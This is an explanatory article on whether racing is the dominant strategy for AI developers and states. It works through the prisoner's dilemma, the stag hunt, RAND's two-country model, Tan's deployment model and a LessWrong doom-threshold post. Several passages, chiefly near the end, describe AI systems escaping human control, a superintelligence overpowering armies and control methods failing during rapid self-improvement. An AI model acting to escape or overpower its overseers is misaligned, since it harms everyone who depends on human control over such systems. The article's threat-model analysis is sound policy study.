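# Racing, cooperation and access control among AI developers: is defection the dominant strategy?

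## The AI race described as a game

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are competing to build the most capable systems first, in what is commonly called the AI race. The worry is that each developer may gain by moving faster than it can make its systems safe, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They disagree on whether racing is a developer's best policy whatever its rivals do, or only when it expects them to race. In the first case, someone has to change the incentives, while in the second, good evidence that rivals are slowing down might be enough.

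Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed slowing AI development in Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei, who thought AI might surpass humans at everything in one to two years, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed.

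Hassabis went further in another Davos panel. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he replied, "I think so", according to Transformer's newsletter report from the same week, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Nobody asked Amodei that in the joint session, so his position there was narrower. He wanted more time and thought foreign rivals made it hard to get. Transformer and *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also attribute to Amodei the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world". The Forum's transcript and a second one, published in Gee's (2026) *Letters #314/315*, attribute them to Hassabis, who was answering the moderator's hope that the technology would take a little longer.

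### Players, moves and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes by each player's preferences. In the simplest model of the AI race, two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between racing and pacing. Racing means developing as fast as possible and giving up safety to do so. Pacing means limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can match, and a pause is pacing with zero growth.

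Game theorists call the racing move "defection" and the pacing move "cooperation", terms taken from the prisoner's dilemma. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet if both confess they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect every time. Albert Tucker later added the story about the prisoners.

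Four payoffs are enough to describe any game of this form if the two players have the same interests. Each cell lists the first developer's payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | R, R | S, T |
| **Developer races** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect alone, S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone, and P the punishment for mutual defection. If its rival paces itself, a developer does better by racing when T is greater than R. If its rival races, the developer does better by racing too when P is greater than S. When R is greater than P, both developers are worse off if they both race than if they both pace themselves.

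A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do, so racing is dominant when T exceeds R and P exceeds S. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If each developer has a dominant strategy, those strategies together form an equilibrium. But an equilibrium does not require dominant strategies, since two developers can be in one when each is racing only because the other is.

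### Four games from the same four numbers

Rearranging the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 0 among the four payoffs is enough to produce four quite different situations.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply to a pacer | Best reply to a racer | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Pace | Race | Both pace, or both race |
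| Deadlock | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Pace | Pace | Both pace |

The numbers in the first row come from *Against racing to AGI*, in which the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use them to set out the view they oppose. A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced.

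Exchanging R and T turns the game into a stag hunt. The name goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Neither developer now wants to break a joint slowdown, because it would get 3 instead of 4. Each still wants to race if it thinks the other will, so the outcome depends on how likely each thinks the other is to pace. A developer that gives its rival an even chance of pacing will race, because it expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from pacing. With these numbers, it must put that chance above two thirds before pacing has the higher expected payoff. A race can therefore persist even when all the players would prefer the equilibrium in which everyone paces.

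In deadlock the ordering is T > P > R > S. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control, so a treaty would offer them no mutual gain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory version of the AI race with payoffs in this order. Each round pays a player 2.4 for developing unsafely alone, 2 if both do so, 1 if both develop safely and 0.6 for being the only safe player. Over a whole game, two unsafe players would earn 68 for every 59 earned by two safe ones if unsafe play carried no danger. But each unsafe player also accumulates a private risk of losing everything. Once that risk can climb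 past about 13 percent, two unsafe players would expect to earn less than two safe ones. The race as a whole is then a dilemma, even though unsafe development still pays more in each round.

Harmony is the opposite case. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of how AI agents coordinate, defines it as a game in which cooperation is strictly dominant, which requires R to exceed T and S to exceed P. Oye illustrates it with an economist who thinks a country gains from open trade even when its partners close their markets. An AI developer would be in this position if it believed that becoming a second racer would add danger that outweighed anything it could hope to win.

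### A race in progress does not reveal the game

Mutual racing is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. If every developer is racing and each knows its own interests, an observer can infer that P exceeds S, meaning that each does better racing than standing aside while the others race. The observer cannot infer that T exceeds R, meaning that each would do better racing than slowing down if its rivals had slowed down, because no one can observe that situation during a race. The fact that everyone is racing is therefore much weaker evidence that racing is dominant than it looks.

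Transformer concluded from Davos that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. Hassabis's "I think so" is ambiguous in the same way. If he was comparing a world where everyone pauses with one where everyone races, his answer means that R exceeds P, which is true in both games. If he meant that Google DeepMind would hold back once the others had stopped, then R exceeds T and the game is a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh take the Davos remarks to mean that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did the same. The remarks may also reveal little, since an executive loses nothing by favouring a pause he does not expect. Oye passes on a warning to analysts of international relations that applies here: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock", before asking why a common interest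 went unrealised.

The two sides may also have different payoffs. Suppose one state has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and its rival has those of a stag hunt. The rival would keep to a joint slowdown, but it knows the first state will race, so it races too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a closely related case a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect because defection is dominant for one and the other knows it. The AI race is therefore a problem of trust only if every developer that could win it has stag hunt payoffs.

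### Which move, and which players

"Defection" means at least three things in this literature: developing faster, skipping safety work, and releasing a system early. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the choice is between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Players in the laboratory experiment choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms advance at the same speed and decide only when to stop. The danger in that model comes from developing the technology, and wider use doesn't add to it. Someone who mainly fears misuse would think much of the danger arises at release.

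The distinction matters because the same two companies may face different games when making different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios on AI safety risks, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. If so, a company might willingly run a costly safety test if its competitors ran it too, but refuse to slow its research even if they slowed theirs. These pairings are assumptions used to build the scenarios, so they illustrate this possibility but don't establish it.

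Companies racing within one country also answer to a government that can write rules, inspect and punish, while states racing each other have no such enforcer. Oye starts from the fact that states cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority and so "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises", though he adds that they often manage to cooperate anyway. Companies compete for revenue and market share, whereas states seek security. A theorem about firms may apply to states, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest theirs may, but only if states have the same payoffs and the same means of observing a rival.

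Amodei's argument at Davos depended on separating the race between companies from the race between the United States and China. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The remaining competition would then be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list slowing down one's competitors as one of the two priorities that follow from a decision to race, so chip restrictions meant to buy time for caution among companies may look like defection in the race between countries. Hassabis has since concentrated on the race between companies. Semafor reported that in July 2026 he called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers if major risks emerged. Such a body could enforce an agreement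 among American companies but would have no authority over Chinese ones.

### The prize and the disaster

Most disagreement over which ordering applies is about two quantities. One is the first-mover advantage, or how much more the winner of the race gets than the runner-up. A large first-mover advantage raises T and lowers S, and both changes favour racing. At the extreme, it is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Many advocates of racing expect this advantage to go to whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.

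Shared disaster risk is the chance of a catastrophe that harms every developer, including any that held back. It reduces the payoffs from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, suppose for illustration that a race by even one developer carries a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0, the same as losing. T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, falls from 4 to 4 × (1 − *d*). Once *d* exceeds one quarter, T is below 3, the payoff from joint pacing, and joint pacing becomes an equilibrium. P, the payoff when both race, also shrinks but stays above S, the payoff from holding back alone, so a developer whose rival is racing still races. If the disaster were much worse than losing, a far smaller *d* would make joint pacing an equilibrium, so the dispute depends heavily on estimates of the danger and judgements of how bad losing would be.

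Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own table along these lines. They cut P from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks of a race, but this alone doesn't change anyone's choice, since 1 still beats 0. They also cut T from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would obtain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because with T and R tied at 3, racing does as well as pacing against a developer that paces and better against one that races. T would have to fall below 3 before the advice changed, and they ask readers to treat the numbers only as a ranking.

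The ranking can also change over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, while the risk is low relative to the profits from further progress, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Two companies could therefore start in a game where racing is dominant and move into one where it is not, without any change in their motives.

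People have proposed four responses, each of which changes the payoffs or the players. Restricting access limits who may use, copy or build an advanced AI capability, which keeps some potential racers out. Open release publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and modify it. This shrinks the leader's prize and gives up control over who has the capability. Joint rules among companies, with or without national regulation behind them, lower the payoff from racing for every company they cover. International agreements commit states to a slower pace, but there is no authority above the states to enforce them.

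## The case that racing is the dominant strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that whoever first built superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, would gain a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and suffered 292 deaths. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large an advantage, even against a nuclear power, because the leader could find hidden submarines and sabotage missiles before launch. If AI systems were rapidly improving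 themselves by then, a lead of a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner concluded that hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a state months behind might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and afraid that the other would do so first. Arms control in the 1980s, by contrast, left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither could gain much from a secret crash programme, because the other could still retaliate. A ban on superintelligence would leave nobody with a comparable deterrent, so a single cheater could overpower everyone else. In the notation of the two-by-two game, he was claiming that T exceeds R, meaning that a state does better by racing even if its rival holds back.

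His advice was more cautious than that suggests. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules. He thought a lead of only two months would leave no margin for caution. In September 2026, Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* described American worries about freely downloadable Chinese models that were nearly as powerful as American ones. If the gap stays that small, following his advice means entering the close race he considered most dangerous.

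### The argument in Washington

The US defense secretary made a similar argument in January 2026. In an AI strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about how quickly the military adopts AI, not how quickly companies develop it.

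Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Washington on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Four days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and several of his main rivals agreed. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (AP, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*), and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament" (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). By November the US and Chinese governments had begun a dialogue on superintelligence. As Bessent described it, the dialogue covered model testing and serious incidents, without any commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

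Most of these remarks support a weaker claim than dominance, since a dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the rival does. Bessent also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. That is a reason to race against a rival that is racing. Stanley's phrase gives the same kind of reason, since disarmament is unilateral only if the other side keeps its weapons. Neither man was explaining what the United States should do if China did pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four main assumptions behind the case for racing, and one of them, that someone else is racing or soon will be, would be unnecessary if racing were dominant.

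David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, wrote that a developer frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He pointed out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face huge liability claims. If he is right, caution can be in a company's financial interest even when its competitors race.

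### RAND's two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the dispute using four quantities in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report. They meant the model to be neutral, and it yields racing or restraint depending on the values of those quantities. Two countries make a single, simultaneous choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which moves resources away from reducing risk. Choosing the baseline does not pause development, because one of the two countries always ends up developing AGI.

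The winner receives A. The runner-up receives B, which comes from adopting AGI after the other country has developed it. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers loss of control over AGI, its misuse to make weapons, and conflict between great powers. The expected payoffs to one country are as follows.

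| | Rival paces | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country paces** | (A + B)/2 | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | (A + B)/2 − *c* |

Suppose the rival paces. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Winning instead of losing is worth A − B, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), and the price is *c*. Racing is therefore the better reply to a pacing rival when

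(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

The table also shows that accelerating is always the better reply to an accelerating rival, so racing is dominant exactly when the gain is larger than *c*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would still be better off by *c* if they both paced. When *c* is larger than the gain, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same ordering of payoffs as a stag hunt.

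For illustration, if A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared cost *c* | Both pace | Accelerates alone | Paces alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 | Stag hunt |

The cost *c* is an expected value, so a small chance of an enormous loss can make it large. If each country would lose 400 in a disaster, *c* reaches 20 when acceleration raises the probability of disaster by five percentage points.

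The other quantities matter just as much. If accelerating barely improves a country's chances, so that *x* is 0.45, the gain drops to 4 and racing is not dominant even at *c* = 12. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" suggests that defeat would be very bad, which strengthens the case for racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but the inequality depends only on the difference between A and B, so B can also be negative. If defeat were as bad as victory is good, with B at −100, the gain would be 40 and racing would be dominant even at *c* = 20.

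Advocates of racing also argue that *c* is low. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of their case, research on aligning AI with human intentions may depend on studying more capable systems and using them as researchers. Slower development would then delay safety work too, and caution would improve safety less than it seems to. Abraham and colleagues' formula gives the condition under which racing is dominant, but they do not estimate any of the four quantities. Whether the condition holds remains an empirical disagreement.

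### Why the model favours racing against a racer

Against an accelerating rival, a country in this model gets (A + B)/2 − *c* by accelerating and *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* by pacing. Both payoffs subtract the same *c*, so in the example accelerating yields 16 more than pacing whether *c* is 12 or 12,000. The rival has already exposed everyone to the full danger, so a country that holds back lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

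Mutual trust is therefore hard to establish even when *c* is high. A country that is unsure of its rival should pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace exceeds the gain divided by *c*. At *c* = 20, that threshold is 16/20, or 80 percent. Doubling *c* to 40 lowers it to 40 percent, so a more frightening disaster reduces the trust required, but never to zero.

All of this depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their model, and later models of the race change it. Suppose instead that each country that races imposes a cost of 20 on everyone. A country facing a racer would then get 24 by pacing and 20 by racing, so pacing would be its best choice whatever the rival did. If the first racer imposed a cost of 12 and the second added 18, each country would want to race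 only if the other did not, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they assume that the cost is the same whether one country races or both.

The model also imposes *c* when the cautious country wins against a rival that was accelerating. That makes sense if the danger comes from the race itself, such as a war between the competitors, but less so if it comes from a carelessly built AGI, which a cautious winner would have avoided building. If only a reckless winner caused the disaster, a cautious country facing a racer would have a 30 percent chance of preventing it. Joining the race would give up that chance, an expected loss of 0.3*c*, so it would be worthwhile only if *c* were below about 53, and caution would be dominant above that level.

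### When AGI could arrive in any round

Countries revise their plans as the technology advances, so Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect interim returns, such as income from less advanced AI, and play again. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the single game, and the game ends.

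In the simpler version each country picks one pace and keeps to it until the end. Let C be the interim return to each country when both pace, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. Joint pacing is an equilibrium if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < C − F.

With *p* at 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. At *c* = 12, the lone racer's advantage at the end is 16 − 12 = 4, so pacing must earn about 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone to make up the difference. That seems unlikely for companies or countries whose income depends on having the best model. At *c* = 20, joint pacing survives even if the lone racer earns up to 0.44 more per round.

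Caution becomes easier to sustain when countries can respond to what their rivals did earlier. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries pace until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for ever. If D is the interim return to each country when both accelerate, neither wants to defect as long as

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](C − D) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *p*(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a permanent race. The right side is what it gains, from a better chance of winning and any extra income, during the one round in which it races alone. Suppose first that the interim returns are all equal and *c* is 12. The condition becomes 12 > 16(1 − *p*), so the threat works whenever the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below 75 percent. With the same numbers, racing was dominant in the single game.

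Unequal interim returns can reverse that result. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, the comparison between C and D outweighs everything else, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that caution can last if C is greater than D. But if joint racing returned 2 more per round to each country than joint pacing, the extra return over nine expected rounds would be 18. That exceeds the shared loss of 12, so a permanent race would leave each country better off. A long wait for AGI therefore helps caution only if joint pacing returns more per round than joint racing.

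### Why the end of the game matters

The folk theorem in game theory shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each fears losing the other's cooperation later. The result fails if the players know which round is last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

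AGI weakens the folk theorem because its arrival ends the game. A country that defects in the round when AGI arrives improves its odds of winning and is never punished. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival the same in every round, so the countries get no warning of the last round, though real developers may well get one. If both countries knew that AGI was certain to arrive in a particular round, at *c* = 12 they would both race in that round, and cooperation would unravel backwards through the earlier rounds unless pacing had the higher payoff in those rounds. At *c* = 20 cooperation could survive, because pacing together is an equilibrium even in the last round.

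The repeated model also favors caution by assuming that each round's odds depend only on what the two countries do in that round. A country that has cheated for several rounds loses its advantage as soon as its rival starts racing too. Aschenbrenner's "breakout" is instead a lead that lasts, and perhaps grows, which makes a single undetected defection far more valuable. The grim trigger strategy also requires each country to notice a defection by the next round, and Abraham and colleagues say that punishment cannot work without some means of detection.

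### Deploying at an expected loss

In RAND's model, fear can restrain the players, since a high enough *c* makes joint pacing an equilibrium. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this restraint disappears once a race is under way. Tan models the decision to deploy AGI at the end of the race and finds a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy even though they expect a loss from doing so.

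Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, K the cost of ruin to each player, and I the cost of the investment. In the extreme case where the runner-up gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

- for the player that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)K − I
- for the player that waits: −(1 − π)K

Both players lose the same amount, K, in a disaster, so K doesn't affect whether deploying first is better than coming second. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I. Suppose that V is 80, K is 100, I is 10, and the system has an even chance of being safe (π = 0.5). The first player to deploy then has an expected payoff of −20, and the second has −50. If K were 1,000, the expected payoffs would be −470 and −500, so deploying first would still be better by 30.

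The suicide region consists of the values of V at which deploying first is better than coming second but still results in a loss. It runs from 20 to 120 when K is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when K is 1,000. A greater danger raises only the upper limit, so it widens the range in which players deploy at a loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Because greater danger does not make players in the AI race less willing to deploy, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

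The cancellation in Tan's model also occurs in RAND's when the rival is already accelerating. It is decisive in Tan's model because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, an assumption Tan states when comparing the two models. But a player that expected its rival to hold back for good would get 0 by waiting and −20 by deploying. Inside the suicide region, deploying is therefore the best reply only if the rival is about to deploy. This is the pattern of a stag hunt, so racing is not strictly dominant in Tan's model.

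The result also requires the prize to go almost entirely to the winner. If the runner-up could expect half of it, coming first would bring no extra reward to offset the cost of the investment, and the suicide region would vanish. Ruin must also be equally likely whichever developer deploys. This is a strong condition because Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, and a developer that no longer feared being overtaken might use the extra time. Suppose one player's decision to wait led its rival to raise the chance of safety from 50 to 70 percent. With K at 1,000, the expected loss would be 300 from waiting and 470 from deploying, so the size of the disaster would deter deployment.

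Tan also considers the opposite case, in which a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. K then affects the comparison again, because the value of deploying first rises by K multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the first example, a developer that put its own chance of being safe at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 would add 10 to the value of deploying first. That would cover its whole investment, so it would deploy a system with no economic value just to keep the rival from deploying. Tan attributes this motive to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom has justified competing at the frontier partly by the shortcomings of others. If both developers think their own system is safer, greater fear of a disaster makes each hurry more.

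Tan proposes sharing the prize or making the deployer pay for unsafe deployment. In the example where each player loses 100 from ruin (K = 100), guaranteeing the runner-up about 45 percent of the prize would delay deployment until it benefited the two players jointly. A penalty of 200, twice each player's loss, would do the same if only the deployer paid it. The deployer would have to post the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the loss from global ruin, and expects liability to work best against disasters that are severe but survivable.

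## The case that the race is a problem of trust

Under some conditions in both RAND's and Tan's models, a developer does best to hold back if it can rely on its rival to do the same. Some writers think the real race already meets those conditions, making it a stag hunt in which the developers lack trust. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, an early advocate of slowing down, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a machine that could seize control of the world need not hurry to build a safer one first, because they could also try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace added that even a purely selfish developer may have nothing to gain from going fast, however hard everyone appears to be racing.

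### When doom outweighs victory

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives the argument a simple mathematical form. Two players each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Otherwise, whoever builds it first loses control of it with probability *q*, in which case both players get the doom payoff D, a large negative number. With probability 1 − *q*, the winner keeps control and gets W, while the loser gets L. The post sets L equal to −W, treating the winner's gain as the loser's loss, and gives each player an even chance of winning if both build.

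In the notation of the two-by-two game, the expected payoffs are

- both pause: R = 0
- build alone: T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*|D|
- pause alone: S = (1 − *q*)L − *q*|D|
- both build: P = (1 − *q*)(W + L)/2 − *q*|D|

A player whose rival pauses gains by building only if T is above 0, which requires (1 − *q*)W > *q*|D|. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives W > *q*(W + |D|), so building alone pays only while

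*q* < W/(W + |D|).

Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt. Each player wants to pause if the other does, but still wants to build if the other builds because, as in RAND's model, one builder creates as much danger as two.

If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, and if doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post's author considers a ratio of 9 conservative because doom would mean permanent loss of control over the future and probably extinction. With W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, the payoffs on either side of the threshold are as follows.

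| Chance of doom *q* | Both pause | Builds alone | Pauses alone | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |

Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Hassabis thinks it is probably not negligible. The author concludes from these estimates that an agreement with China is possible in game-theoretic terms. But at a ratio of 9, an estimate of exactly 10 percent is on the threshold, not above it, so the conclusion needs either a higher estimate or a worse doom. An agreement between states also depends on the governments' estimates, not those of company executives.

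### Why the fear of losing drops out

The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that AGI has nothing in common with nuclear deterrence. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if safety advocates are right about AGI, Ash wrote, building it is the same as firing it, so a state that had paused could not retaliate against one that built it in secret. Ash therefore thought a pause would make sense only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%". The formula's threshold is 50 percent only when doom is exactly as bad as victory is good.

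The author also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons works better than Ash allows. In the post's example of a nuclear standoff, a country that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, a country that waits and is struck loses 5, and each loses 4 if both strike. This is also a stag hunt, because neither country wants to start a war but each would rather strike than be the only one struck.

Ash's worry was about L, the payoff from losing. But L does not appear in R or T, because a player can't lose the race when both pause or when it builds alone. So no matter how bad losing would be, it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

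Fear of defeat does make cooperation harder to reach in a stag hunt. When *q* is 20 percent in the table, a player should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If the penalty for losing were 40 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 67 percent. Fear can therefore keep two players racing when both would rather stop, even though it does not make racing dominant.

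In RAND's formula, by contrast, a worse defeat does strengthen the case for racing against a rival that holds back. This is because RAND's model assumes that someone always develops AGI, so a country that holds back alongside its rival still has an even chance of coming second, whereas in the post a joint pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. A temporary pause would fall between these two cases, and the sooner a government expects it to end, the more it has to worry about who will be ahead when it does.

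### What the threshold leaves out

A commenter on the post objected that victory might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could devote the resources of the reachable universe to its own values. If victory were twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 67 percent. The commenter doubted that real leaders think this way, but suggested a more ordinary motive for racing, which is that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a long pause as a death sentence. The author replied that few government officials take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected officials to start considering it at about the time they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

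The values that matter are those of whoever makes the decision, and they can differ greatly from the public's, as Grace pointed out in Time in 2023. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. A company's leaders can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while the public they put at risk would be better off if even one company stopped.

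Leaders may also doubt the danger. Anyone who puts *q* below the threshold has a reason to race, whatever the experts think. If the gain from winning is also larger than the loss from defeat, a low enough *q* produces deadlock, in which both players prefer the race to a joint pause. With L at −2 in the example above, this happens when *q* is below about 4 percent.

The post assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, either by preventing later ones or by defeating them. This assumption counts against pausing. The author acknowledged in the replies that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause doom, pausing might become best whatever the rival did. If both developers build, each system has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping control, and either could destroy everyone, the chance of doom is 36 percent instead of 20. Building when the rival builds then yields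 −32.4, which is worse than the −26 from standing aside, so the game is harmony. With doom 9 times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes harmony once *q* exceeds about 11 percent, barely above the threshold for a stag hunt. The case for pausing therefore depends a good deal on whether a safe winner could stop a careless runner-up.

### What would the winner get?

The post takes the value of winning the race as given. Two other works argue that advocates of racing overrate that value, and conclude from this that the race is a stag hunt. They make opposite assumptions about military power.

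Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and assume that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that, on these premises, a race would be disastrous even for the state in front, which lowers both T and P.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They think the United States could avoid this only if its rivals were unaware of what was at stake, deceived about its progress, or confident of winning themselves. If rivals were unaware, the United States would have no reason to race. Deception is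 unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres. If rivals were confident, the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead that gave it time for safety work. Espionage wouldn't remove the danger either, because the leader would lose its advantage if rivals could steal the technology, and rivals would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

A leading country that avoided war would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. The system would have to improve extremely quickly to overpower every army and every competing AI system. Existing methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement, when researchers have the least time to replace them. Even a fully controlled system would give a few officials or executives the same advantage over their own country that the country had over the rest of the world. An American victory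 could therefore end liberal democracy, even if the goal was to protect it.

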